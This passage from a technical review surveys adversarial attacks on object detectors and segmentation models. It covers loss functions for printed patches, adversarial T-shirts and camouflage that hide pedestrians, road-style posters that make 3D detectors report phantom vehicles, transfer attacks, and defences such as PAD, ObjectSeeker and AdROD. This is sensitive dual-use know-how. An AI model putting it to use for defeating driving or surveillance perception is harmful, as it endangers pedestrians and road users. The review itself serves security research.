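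An attacker can target both tasks directly by maximising the sum of their losses. This attack reduced a detector's mAP from 29.8 to 0.12 and a segmentation model's from 19.8 to 0.37. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit therefore propose a defence that checks whether the two models agree. Their consistency score measures the share of reported objects with the same position and label in both outputs. It averaged 0.91 on clean images and 0.34 under the joint attack. When they designed an attack that also optimises for agreement, the score rose to 0.52, but the check still distinguished attacked images from clean ones well.

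All these attacks cause as many errors as possible, which makes the two models likely to disagree. The consistency score counts only objects that at least one model reports, so if both models missed the same pedestrian but agreed on everything else, their score would still be perfect. An attack that hides one object from both models would be a harder test of the defence.

### Printed patches

Metzen's group pointed out that its method does not directly allow a physical attack, because the attacker must control the digital image exactly. With a printed poster, an attacker controls only the pixels that show it, and can affect the labels of other pixels only if their receptive fields include part of the poster. With the camera from the earlier distance table, a 1 by 2 m poster seen from 20 m away covers 50 by 100 pixels, or about 0.5 per cent of a 1,280 by 720 pixel image.

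Nesti and colleagues printed a poster of this size, optimised for a particular street scene using the driving simulator CARLA. Two surveys describe the results differently. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that the poster hid the target object. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* reports that patches lowered accuracy but did not easily corrupt the model, and that patches optimised with EOT were more robust than ordinary ones in both the simulator and the real world. The two accounts may be compatible, because a poster can hide one object while most of the other labels in the scene stay correct.

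A smaller test shows that a patch can change the label of the object it is attached to. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) optimised a patch on simulated images of simple shapes and then printed it. When the patch was attached to a real blue cylinder, the model labelled the cylinder's pixels as a cube. This setup is much simpler than a street scene, where background, light and distance all vary.

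Few other physical tests exist. In 2022, the first of the two surveys described physical attacks on segmentation as little studied, and some later work has tested them only in simulation. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), for example, disguised its patches as manhole covers and tested them in simulated driving.

The 2026 multi-task study included a printed stop sign, made with the ShapeShifter method and filmed from a car approaching from 50 m away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 m, but the instance segmentation model still found it. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit had optimised the sign only against the detector. The test shows that a second model can expose an attack on the first, but a sign optimised against the segmentation model, or against both models, might have succeeded.

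So segmentation is not clearly harder to attack than detection when the attacker controls every pixel, although a robustly trained model can take more steps to defeat. Segmentation could plausibly be harder to attack with printed patches. The A4 sheet that hid a person from YOLOv4-tiny at close range covers roughly a tenth of the person's front, and the attack only had to keep the scores of a few boxes below the threshold. To hide the same person from a segmentation model, the sheet would also have to change the labels of the head and legs, which it doesn't touch. Testing this would require optimising printed patterns separately against a detector and a segmentation model with the same backbone, then filming them on the same approach.

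## Do physical attacks work beyond stop signs? People and vehicles

A stop sign is a convenient target because it is flat, rigid and nearly identical to other stop signs, and software can use its corners to calculate how a pattern on its face will appear in a photograph. People are harder targets because they differ in build and posture, and their clothes crease when they move. A car is rigid, but its sides curve and a camera never sees all of them at once.

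*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a conflict between making a pattern fool the model, escape human notice, and keep working when the scene or the model changes. It lists seven attacks from 2020 to 2022 that use clothing to defeat person detection, and five attacks on vehicle detection from 2018 to 2022.

### A patch held in front of the body

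Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body to hide from YOLO v2. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this on a class of objects that vary as much as people do. They optimised the patch on photographs of many different people instead of altered copies of one picture. The software runs the detector to find the people, pastes the patch onto the middle of each one with random changes in size, rotation, brightness and noise, and runs the detector again. The patch should minimise

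α · NPS + β · TV + max C

NPS penalises unprintable colours, and TV penalises speckle. The stop-sign attacks also used both penalties. C is the box confidence, and the maximum runs over all boxes in the image. The constants α and β weight the penalties.

The group also tried lowering the person probability alone, and the product of that and the box confidence. One patch made with the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector's "teddy bear" class seemed to overpower "person". The next table gives the share of people that YOLO v2 still found in the test photographs, at a threshold of 0.4:

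| Patch, pasted digitally | People found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Made to lower the person probability | 77.6% |
| Made to lower the product | 39.3% |
| Made to lower the box confidence | 26.5% |

The first row is 100 per cent by construction, because the group counted as people whatever YOLO v2 had detected in the unaltered photographs. The noise patch is a more useful baseline because it shows the effect of covering part of the body with a meaningless square, which hid 13 per cent of the people. The best patch hid 74 per cent, so about 61 percentage points are due to its pattern.

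The only evidence for the printed patch is video. Thys and colleagues judged that it worked quite well as long as the person held it in the right place, but they reported no counts. In the digital tests, too, most failures occurred when the patch was off-centre. Cheng's group later measured a larger printed sheet, which hid people in about three quarters of cases.

### Cloth that bends

A shirt does not stay flat the way a sheet of cardboard does. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed the patch from Thys's group on a T-shirt and filmed somebody walking in it. The patch succeeded against YOLO v2 in only 18 per cent of cases.

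The usual simulated views shift, rotate, stretch and tilt a pattern as a whole, whereas a crease moves one part of it and leaves the rest where it was. To record how cloth really moves, the group filmed a person in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard. The corners of the squares served as control points, and software matched them between pairs of video frames. It then fitted a thin plate spline, a formula that gives the displacement of every other point on the cloth:

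Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖pᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

φ and ψ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point p, and pᵢ are the control points. The first three terms move, stretch and slant the whole cloth. The sum adds the bending, and each coefficient cᵢ sets how strongly control point i contributes. The software fits the formula twice, once for horizontal and once for vertical displacement.

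The pattern δ then minimises

average over frames i of E[f(x′ᵢ)] + λ · TV(δ)

where x′ᵢ is frame i with the warped pattern on the shirt and f is the highest score of any "person" box. The expectation E runs over random creases as well as the usual changes in size, angle and light. The method is therefore still EOT, with cloth deformation added to the list of transformations. The group also replaced the printability penalty with a measured conversion from screen colours to printed ones, because it had found the penalty hard to balance against the rest of the loss.

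The new pattern succeeded in 74 per cent of cases when the software applied it digitally and in 57 per cent when a person wore it on a printed shirt, about a quarter fewer. The cloth model probably accounts for much of the gap between 57 and 18 per cent, because when Xu and colleagues left it out of their own method, the resulting shirt also did poorly. It cannot account for the whole gap, since the two patterns also differ in their training images and their treatment of colour.

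### From one patch to a whole surface

A pattern on the chest doesn't work when the camera is behind the wearer, so some attacks cover more of the body. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes Universal Physical Camouflage, an attack on Faster R-CNN that uses separate patches for the face, arms and legs. In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues proposed a repeating texture, so that any part of a garment facing the camera contains a usable piece of the pattern. Wu, Lim and colleagues tested posters and clothing in 2020, and their clothing worked less well than their digital patches.

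More coverage makes a pattern more conspicuous, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tries to avoid this by imitating military camouflage. A Voronoi diagram divides an area into cells by assigning each location to its nearest seed point. The attacker fixes a palette of printable colours and optimises only the positions of the seeds. With 256 seeds, this means optimising 512 numbers, compared with 196,608 for a free pattern of 256 by 256 pixels.

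Hard cell borders would give the optimisation no useful gradient, because a tiny movement of a seed changes almost no pixel, and a slightly larger one flips a pixel from one colour to another. The software therefore mixes the colours near a border. At a pixel p, seed i has the weight

wᵢ(p) = exp(−dᵢ(p)/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ(p)/τ)

where dᵢ(p) is the distance from the pixel to the seed and τ is 0.001. If two seeds lie at distances of 0.030 and 0.032 and all others are much farther away, the nearer one supplies 88 per cent of the colour. With distances of 0.030 and 0.040, it supplies practically all of it.

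The tests pasted the patterns onto people in images and ran YOLOv10. The control was an unoptimised Voronoi pattern in the same colours, and the table gives the average precision for five palettes, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Where the pattern was | Unoptimised | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Square patch, COCO photographs | 0.45 | 0.39–0.42 |
| All clothing, computer-generated people | 0.59–0.70 | 0.26–0.29 |
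| All clothing, same people on other backgrounds | 0.86–0.89 | 0.38–0.51 |

Greater coverage only partly explains why adversarial patterns have a larger effect on clothing. When the computer-generated people wore clothes covered in patterns optimised as square patches, average precision fell by only 0.06 to 0.08. The pattern apparently also has to be optimised for the garment.

This is a digital result, and physical tests remain future work. Colour could be a serious obstacle, because replacing one palette with another removed the effect almost completely, and changing a single colour shifted average precision by up to 0.17. Fabric that fades or prints too dark could therefore weaken the attack, even if every cell keeps its shape.

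For vehicles, attackers optimise the surface texture through a renderer, the method used to make Athalye's turtle. The texture has to work from the front, sides and rear, so different parts of it matter at different times. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, one such attack, the Dense Proposals Attack of 2022, worked on a 3D-printed vehicle but produced camouflage that looks suspicious. A printed vehicle, presumably a scale model, has the right shape but not the size or reflective paint of a car in traffic. The evidence that attackers can hide real vehicles is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can hide people.

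### Missed people and misplaced boxes

Many of the success rates for person patches depend on a generous definition of success. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* shows images in which mAP falls almost to zero although the detector still reports a box on every person. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* mentions patches that lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.7 to 0.02 per cent, but that drop does not necessarily mean that the detector stopped detecting people.

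A patch can lower a detector's score without hiding a person, by making the detector split or shrink its boxes. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box of 100 by 300 pixels and the detector reports only the head and shoulders, in a box of 100 by 120. The intersection over union (IoU) is 12,000 / 30,000 = 0.4, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so under mAP the person counts as missed and the smaller box as a false detection. The attack also counts as a success under the common attack success rate. A car would presumably still brake for the smaller box.

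The paper proposes a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate. It counts a person as hidden only if no reported box overlaps them at all, which makes success harder. But it counts an image as successfully attacked if at least one person in it is hidden, which can make success easier. If an image shows five people and a patch hides each independently with a probability of 15 per cent, the patch hides at least one person in 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56 per cent of such images. Against the YOLOv5 model it was made for, the paper's own patch scored 45.3 per cent on the new measure and 41.6 per cent on the common one.

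The paper also used both measures to retest older patterns on YOLO v2, the detector all of them were designed to fool. The figures are averages over eight collections of photographs, seven of them filmed from cars, and all the patterns were digital:

| Pattern | mAP | Common success rate | Practical success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.7% | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Thys's patch | 76.3% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
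| Xu's T-shirt pattern | 74.9% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Wu and Lim's clothing pattern | 74.5% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Hu's repeating texture | 74.7% | 23.2% | 24.1% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 20.7% | 73.3% | 67.2% |
| The paper's own patch | 12.8% | 80.0% | 71.3% |

The first four designed patterns barely beat the random one. Thys's patch hid 74 per cent of people in its original test, but here it beats a random pattern by about five points. The definition of success cannot explain this, because both measures give similar results. A more likely reason is that pedestrians in driving scenes appear much smaller than the people in the photographs Thys's group used to optimise and test the patch.

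The comparison puts the clothing patterns at a disadvantage because it pasted each one onto the person's box as a patch, although Xu's was designed for a shirt and Hu's for a whole garment. The researchers also reimplemented some of the attacks and had an interest in showing that their own was better. Still, the competing T-SEA attack did well, so at least one older patch works on the driving photographs. The REAP benchmark had found a similar gap between simple and realistic digital tests for street signs.

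### Approaching a pedestrian by car

The same researchers also filmed three older patches in their 7 km/h drive towards a pedestrian, and measured the longest uninterrupted period in which the detector missed the person. The table puts these times beside the digital results for YOLOv4-tiny:

| Patch | Digital, practical success rate | Filmed, longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Thys's patch | 26.2% | 0.40 s |
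| NAP (2021) | 30.6% | 0.17 s |
| T-SEA | 44.1% | 0.30 s |
| The paper's own patch | 50.5% | 2.30 s |

A random pattern had a digital success rate of 23.1 per cent. On film, only the newest patch clearly outperformed the others, and digital success poorly predicted the order of the other three. For example, T-SEA did much better than Thys's patch digitally but produced a shorter gap on film.

Whether such gaps are dangerous depends on how long the tracker keeps an object that is no longer detected. Apollo's tracker, with a limit of 0.3 seconds, would have kept the person through the shortest gap and might have lost them briefly in the two slightly longer ones. The 2.3-second gap would outlast even the research tracker that keeps an object for two seconds. However, the person stood still and faced the camera, and the car moved at little more than walking pace. The researchers call this a simple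 test and acknowledge that they could not fully control light and position. It shows that a patch can create a dangerous gap, but not how often this would happen with walking pedestrians and a car at normal speed.

### Posters that create vehicles

An attacker can also make a detector report a person or vehicle that is not there. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! Road-Style Adversarial Creation Attack for Visual 3D Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) did this with posters laid on the road. They attacked 3D detectors, which use camera images to estimate each object's 3D position, size and orientation. An earlier poster by some of the same researchers often worked but looked nothing like a road, so the new ones imitate asphalt.

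The group trained two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into posters, and a discriminator tries to distinguish these from about 2,000 real pictures of road surface, which the group had filmed with a drone. The generator minimises

L_style + λ · L_attack

The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the poster as a real road. The second is the detector's training loss, calculated as if a vehicle stood where the poster lies. The software then searches the generator's posters for one that works well in a particular scene.

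Digital tests placed posters of 2 by 4 m in street scenes, 7 to 10 m from the car. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre with a confidence above 0.1. The table gives the success rates in per cent for three detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Poster | BEVDet | BEVDet4D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Random pattern | 8.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
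| Photograph of a real vehicle | 30.4 | 45.1 | 6.3 |
| Road-style | 62.6 | 49.1 | 44.5 |
| Earlier, conspicuous poster | 91.0 | 86.9 | 82.6 |

Imitating the road thus makes the attack a good deal less effective, which fits the conflict that Wei's group describes. An ordinary photograph of a vehicle fooled BEVDet4D almost as often as the road-style poster did. Much of the effect on that detector may therefore not require adversarial optimisation, although a flat picture of a car would attract attention. The low threshold of 0.1 also makes false objects easier to create.

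Wang and colleagues then printed a poster on banner fabric and tested it on a detector they had trained for their own camera. The attack worked in 170 of 344 cases in sunlight (49.4 per cent), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3 per cent) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5 per cent). Creases and partial covering reduced the success rate less than shade did, to 40.2 and 43.8 per cent. The group concluded that overall colour matters more than local damage, because the attack is spread across the whole poster.

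The printed and digital rates are hard to compare because the physical tests used a different detector and the group reports no physical rates for an ordinary poster or an empty road. The 62.6 per cent for BEVDet also comes from posters adapted to each scene, which is impossible with a single printed poster on a road that many cars use. Without that adaptation, a randomly chosen poster succeeded in 23.4 per cent of cases.

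A false object also has to last long enough to enter the tracker. A camera recording 20 frames per second captures about seven frames as a car travelling at 30 km/h moves from 10 to 7 m away. If the detector reported a vehicle in 49.4 per cent of frames, independently of one another, it would report one in four consecutive frames on 15 per cent of approaches. Real frames resemble each other, so the true rate could be higher. A system that needs fewer than four consecutive detections to react would be easier to fool. The group did not test a tracker or a planner.

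### Removing or masking the patch

A visible patch differs from its surroundings, so a defence can look for it and remove it before the detector runs. This works only if the defence recognises the patch and removing it leaves enough of the object to detect.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested its patch against PAD, a defence that finds patches and paints them black. On INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs, PAD lowered the attack's practical success rate from 23.3 to 18.0 per cent. It helped slightly on two driving datasets, but on two others it made the attack succeed more often, raising the rate from 38.4 to 50.7 per cent on one of them. PAD often missed small patches or found only part of them, and sometimes painted over buildings instead. Another defence, NAPGuard, located patches with an average precision of 99.5 per cent on INRIA but only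 43 to 58 per cent on the driving datasets. The researchers had not adapted their patch to either defence, so both failures came from the change of scenery.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several older defences with its own on the same digital attacks. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) weakens areas with strong local contrast. Segment-and-Complete (SAC) and Jedi try to locate the patch, SAC with a trained network and Jedi by looking for areas of unusually high information content. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent against a small version of YOLO, at a threshold of 0.3. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly. "Fixed" and "free" refer to the patch's position on the car.

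| Defence | Person, rectangular patch | Person, square patch | Car, fixed | Car, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 58.7 | 91.3 | 86.8 |
| LGS | 56.3 | 29.8 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| SAC | 63.5 | 12.4 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Jedi | 58.7 | 33.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| ObjectSeeker | 52.4 | 33.6 | 91.3 | 87.3 |
| AdROD | 17.2 | 8.8 | 24.7 | 28.8 |

SAC works well against the square patch on a person but barely works against the rectangular one, probably because it learned to find square patches with fine texture. A detector adversarially trained on attacked stop signs did well against stop-sign patches, but the rectangular patch still succeeded on 67.6 per cent of people. None of these defences guarantees protection against unfamiliar patches. The attacks in the table were optimised against the undefended detector.

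ObjectSeeker uses a different principle, certified masking, which can guarantee that a patch of a given size won't hide an object. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part covered. The guarantee holds for an object if, for every place where the patch could lie, at least one copy covers the patch completely and still lets the detector find the object. That copy contains nothing the attacker controls, so the patch can't hide the object even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and adapts to it.

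The condition is hard to meet when the patch is on the object. A mask that covers a pattern on someone's chest also covers the chest, so the detector has to recognise the person from the head and legs. The method gives no guarantee for objects that fail the condition. In the table, ObjectSeeker gave some protection to people and none to cars. These results may understate its protection, because a masked copy can yield a box around only the visible part of an object, and a badly placed box counts as a success for the attacker.

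Certified masking is also slow. Wu and colleagues measured that ObjectSeeker takes 97 times as long to run as the undefended detector. Their onboard computer processes 66.9 images per second without a defence, so ObjectSeeker would take about 1.4 seconds per image.

Masking has the opposite task against posters that create false objects, because it must remove those objects without losing real ones. Wang and colleagues trained a network to find posters and blank them out. This cut the conspicuous poster's success rate against BEVDet from 91.0 to 19.7 per cent, but the road-style posters' rate fell only from 62.6 to 32.4 per cent. Retraining the detector on images with posters brought the conspicuous one below 2 per cent, while the road-style ones still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The road-style posters are harder to learn because the generator produces a new one from every set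 of random numbers, whereas the conspicuous poster is a single fixed pattern.

### A detector that changes with every frame

AdROD does not look for patches. It creates several new versions of the detector for each frame, so that an attacker cannot know in advance which models a pattern will have to fool. Small auxiliary networks turn random numbers into changes to the detector's weights:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

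Θ is the original table of weights in one layer, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same size as Θ. For a layer of 256 by 256 weights, generating B and A with a width of 4 takes 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. Each version of the detector also receives its own copy of the image, with the pixels shuffled within every 4-by-4 block. Training teaches the versions to detect objects in their shuffled images.

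AdROD then runs ten versions of the detector on the frame. A patch rarely fools all of them equally, so their confidence scores for boxes around an attacked object vary widely, whereas ordinary false detections tend to look similar in every version. AdROD uses this disagreement to decide which low-confidence boxes to keep. On clean images, mAP fell only from 56.2 to 54.1 per cent, but speed dropped from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. A faster variant runs the extra versions only when an object that the car was tracking suddenly disappears for three frames. This variant cannot help with a person the detector has never seen, because the car was not tracking that person.

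The physical tests covered only stop signs, and the figures for people and cars come from digital patches. The printed sign did not fool the undefended YOLO from 20 to 12 m away, but it did in 78 per cent of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m. Over the whole approach, AdROD reduced the attack's success rate to 2.5 per cent, and the faster variant reduced it to 5.8 per cent. Protection was much weaker in a third-party security challenge, where a car drove towards the sign at 20 km/h. The attack succeeded in 75.9 per cent of frames without a defence, 31.0 per cent with AdROD and 34.5 per cent with the faster variant.

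Wu and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to the defence. The attacker knows everything except the random numbers the detector is using at that moment, so they generate sample versions of the detector and optimise one pattern against all of them. In digital tests on stop signs, this raised the success rate against AdROD from 19.5 to at most 25.7 per cent. An attacker who also tried to make the versions agree succeeded less often.

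These results are encouraging, but the attack may have been too weak to test AdROD properly. A pattern optimised against ten sample versions succeeded less often than one optimised against two. Its success rate was lower even on the original detector, which was part of the same optimisation, falling from about 62 to 22 per cent. That could mean that no pattern fools so many versions at once, or that the optimisation stopped before it found one. JPEG compression also looked protective until Arnab's group adapted its attack. A longer search with more sample versions would be a better test, and the AdROD paper reports no adaptive attack on people or cars.

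## Do attacks carry over to a detector the attacker has not seen?

Most of the strong results so far come from attackers who had the detector's weights. Outsiders seldom have the weights of the detector in a car or surveillance camera, so they usually have to optimise a printed pattern on a surrogate, a model they do have. They then hope the pattern transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim, the detector in use. Most of the 2018 ShapeShifter signs lost much of their effect on other detectors, and published attacks later failed on three of four commercial cars. If patterns rarely transfer, deployed detectors may be fairly safe even though every common design fails against an attacker with full access.

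### What two detectors share

Two detectors can differ at every step, whereas two classifiers receive the same crop and return one label each. Detectors resize images differently, for example. A patch 40 pixels wide in a 1,280 by 720 pixel image becomes about 33 pixels wide in the original Faster R-CNN, 13 in a YOLO model with a 416-pixel input and 9 in the smaller version of SSD. The unseen detector may also lack the output that the attack targets. Many attacks on YOLO lower its box confidence, but SSD has no separate score for this. Detectors also use different confidence thresholds.

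On the other hand, many detectors use the same few backbones, pretrained on ImageNet, and are then trained on the same datasets, such as COCO. Two detectors with the same backbone probably compute similar features before their designs diverge, so an attack on those features might work on both. Perturbations made for a detector can even worsen the output of a segmentation model with the same backbone.

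### Attacking the shared features

Xie and colleagues reported in 2017 that perturbations from their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation, transfer between networks to some extent. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, tested the algorithm on a detector of a different design. It cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN, the surrogate, from 70 to 5 per cent, but that of SSD only from 68 to 64 per cent. Wei and colleagues attributed the weak transfer to the algorithm's loss, which applies to region proposals, because SSD has none.

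Their own attack keeps that loss and adds one for the backbone's features:

L = Σₘ ‖Aₘ ∘ (Xₘ − Rₘ)‖

Xₘ is the grid of features from layer m, Rₘ is a fixed grid of random values, and ∘ means multiplication position by position. Minimising L replaces the image's features with noise, and the weight Aₘ concentrates the attack on objects. A pixel's weight is the sum of the scores of all proposals that cover it, divided by the total number of proposals. If 60 of 300 proposals cover a pixel with an average score of 0.9, its weight is 0.18. A pixel of sky covered by three proposals, each with a score of 0.1, has a weight of 0.001.

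The group trained a network to produce the altered image in one pass instead of optimising each image separately. The network takes 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 seconds for Dense Adversary Generation. Like Dense Adversary Generation, the new attack left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 5 per cent, but it reduced SSD's mAP to 20 per cent.

Both detectors use VGG-16 as their backbone, however, so the result shows only that an attack can transfer between two detection methods built on the same kind of features. Wei and colleagues expected the attack to work on most detectors, since most have a feature network, but a detector with a different backbone would test this better. The comparison may also be unfair to Dense Adversary Generation, because that method stops as soon as every proposal has a wrong label, and a perturbation that barely fools its surrogate model is less likely to fool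 another one.

### Changing the rest of the scene

The Illinois group had argued that a sign's surroundings help a detector recognise it. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) use this idea in an attack, altering the surroundings to support the false label.

They first count how often each pair of object classes appears together in ordinary photographs, and record typical distances and relative sizes. In their example, the attacker wants a detector to label a bird as a table, and a chair accompanies a table with a probability of 0.46. The software therefore picks "chair" as a likely label for a second bird in the picture, and may also add a chair that isn't there, at a typical distance from the false table. The TOG attack then computes the perturbation by adjusting the image until a detector's output matches the chosen labels.

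The attack first alters only the bird and tries the result on the victim detector. If that fails, it changes or adds one more object and tries again, up to six times. The attacker sees only the victim's final boxes and labels, and uses them to decide when to stop. With changes limited to 10 to 30 brightness levels, this method raised the success rate on unseen detectors by more than 10 percentage points on average, and by about 20 at most, compared with altering the target object alone. The eight detectors included two-stage, single-pass and transformer designs.

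A system could also check whether the objects it detects belong together. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) uses this stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the target object receives the false label and a separate context check finds no contradiction among all the detected objects. The attacker cannot test the attack on the victim system beforehand and relies on knowing which objects normally occur together.

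These methods need control of every pixel in the image. A person with a sticker can make the detector mislabel one sign, but cannot also make it mistake a parked car across the street for an object that better fits the sign's false label.

### Several surrogates and a few queries

An attacker with several surrogates can optimise one perturbation against all of them:

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_N L_N

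where Lᵢ is the attack's loss on surrogate i and αᵢ its weight. A perturbation that fools five different models is more likely to fool a sixth than one tuned to a single model.

Equal weights can be a poor choice because detectors' losses come on different scales. If one surrogate's loss is typically around 40 and another's around 0.8, the first will dominate the gradient and the perturbation may never fool the second. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) therefore balances the weights before querying the victim. If a perturbation fails to fool the victim, the attack adjusts the weights, computes a new perturbation and tries again. The paper reports that one image can fool several unseen models at the same time, including detectors and segmentation models, but that the method depends on having a diverse set of surrogates.

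This saves queries because the search adjusts only one number per surrogate, whereas a 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528 values. The best results are for attacks on classifiers. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), adjusting the weights fooled the classifier VGG-19 on 95.9 per cent of images, with an average of 3.0 queries. An attack that started from the same kind of ensemble and then searched over pixels succeeded on 64.7 per cent, with an average of 34.1 queries. Detectors are probably harder to fool, for the reasons above.

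An attacker without a surrogate can learn only from the victim detector's outputs. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) uses only the boxes a detector returns and the top score of each. It runs several random searches in parallel, each flipping the sign of the perturbation inside rectangles, so that brightened pixels become darker and vice versa. Rectangles make sense because changing a single pixel would barely affect the scores, so each query would provide almost no information. The attack works on mainstream detectors, and its perturbations also transfer to some others.

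Cai and colleagues note that query-based attacks often need hundreds or thousands of queries. That may be practical against an online service that returns detections, but against a car, each query could mean printing a new sign and driving past it. Someone who owns the same model of car could make six attempts but not a thousand, so an attack that combines good surrogates with a few queries is the more realistic threat.

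### Patches made on a single surrogate

*T-SEA* (2022) tries to get the benefit of an ensemble from one model. It keeps varying the training images, the surrogate and the patch during optimisation, so the patch cannot depend on any one detail of the surrogate. *T-SEA* tested each patch on seven detectors that had not been used to make it. Their average mAP was 9.2 per cent for one surrogate, 14.2 for another and 40.3 for a third. These averages were 17 to 27 points lower than with AdvPatch, the patch attack from Thys's group. The choice of surrogate can therefore matter as much as the method.

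Later comparisons by other groups do not confirm this advantage. In two studies from 2026, described below, AdvPatch did slightly more damage than T-SEA to the unseen detector, Faster R-CNN. Both studies promoted their own attacks, but there is no obvious reason why either would favour AdvPatch over T-SEA.

### AdvSerial

The first of the two is Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, who designed clothing to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted above a street. The pattern covers about 85 per cent of the body. To favour long gaps in detection over isolated misses, the group rendered people in motion and added a loss that covers eight consecutive frames:

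L = 1 − Σₜ wₜSₜ / Σₜ wₜ

Sₜ is close to 1 if the detector misses the person in frame t and close to 0 if it finds them. The weight wₜ grows with the number of consecutive frames just before t in which the attack succeeded. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and grows by 1 per frame, and the attack works in seven frames out of eight. If it fails in the first frame, the loss is 1/29 = 0.03. If it fails in the last, the loss is 8/36 = 0.22. The loss therefore penalises a detection most when it ends a long run of misses, because an attacker needs such runs to make a tracker drop the person.

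At a simulated junction, the longest gap rose from 10 to 74 frames with the tracker DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 with ByteTrack. It stayed at 13 with QDTrack, which also compares people's appearance between frames. A fourth tracker, which follows an image of the person without using a detector, was almost unaffected.

To test transfer, the group made a separate pattern using each detector and tried each pattern on the other detectors. Deformable DETR is a version of DETR whose attention uses only a few sampled points.

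| Pattern made on | Tested on | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10–74.67% |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |

A detection counted only if its confidence and its IoU with the person both exceeded 0.5. By this standard, Faster R-CNN missed 5.5 to 6.3 per cent of people in plain white, grey or randomly patterned clothes. The weakest pattern made using YOLO therefore hid people no better than plain white clothes did, and the strongest hid fewer than a third of people.

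Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two directions to differences in the detectors' output stages and training. The gap could also mean that YOLO models are easier to fool, since YOLOv2 missed 13 to 17 per cent of people even in the plain and random clothes. The pattern itself also seems to matter, because results differed when the group compared patterns in simulated scenes with five kinds of weather, apparently with YOLOv5 as the victim. The pattern made on Deformable DETR hid more people in every kind of weather than those made on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. In fog, it hid 79 per cent of people, compared with 64 per cent for the YOLOv3 pattern and 69 per cent for the YOLOv5 pattern. An attacker who does not know the victim may therefore do better with a transformer as the surrogate.

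One result in the paper conflicts with the table above. In a comparison with earlier attacks, a pattern supposedly made on YOLOv2 hid 79.24 per cent of people from Faster R-CNN, but the maximum in the transfer test was 29.90 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference. The seven earlier patterns in the comparison, all made on YOLOv2, hid only 20 to 30 per cent, which is consistent with the transfer test. Until somebody repeats the test, the 79 per cent result is weak evidence that attacks transfer to Faster R-CNN.

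Even within the YOLO family, how well an attack transfers depends on the version. With the pattern made on YOLOv2, YOLOv8 found 63.8 per cent of people and YOLOv10 found 67.1, but YOLOv12 found 92.4. The seven earlier patterns left YOLOv12 finding 93 to 98 per cent, so the new one had almost no additional effect. YOLOv12 has little in common with YOLOv2 except the name and the single-pass approach. Its backbone is attention-based, while YOLOv2 has a small convolutional one.

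The group also tested Sparse4D, a 3D detector that combines information over time. It missed 65.8 per cent of people with the AdvSerial pattern and 36.0 per cent of people with no pattern. The T-shirt pattern from Xu's group reached 64.6 per cent, even though it was not trained to cause long runs of misses, which is how the researchers explained AdvSerial's result.

The paper's main physical result does not involve transfer, because the group designed the printed garment using YOLOv5 and tested it on the same detector. When people wore the garment in front of a real surveillance camera, YOLOv5 missed them in 392 of 525 images, or 75 per cent.

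### Why other studies report strong transfer

Two papers from April 2026 reach more alarming conclusions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that its attack, TriPatch, transfers strongly between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. The other paper, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), presents an attack called AdvAD.

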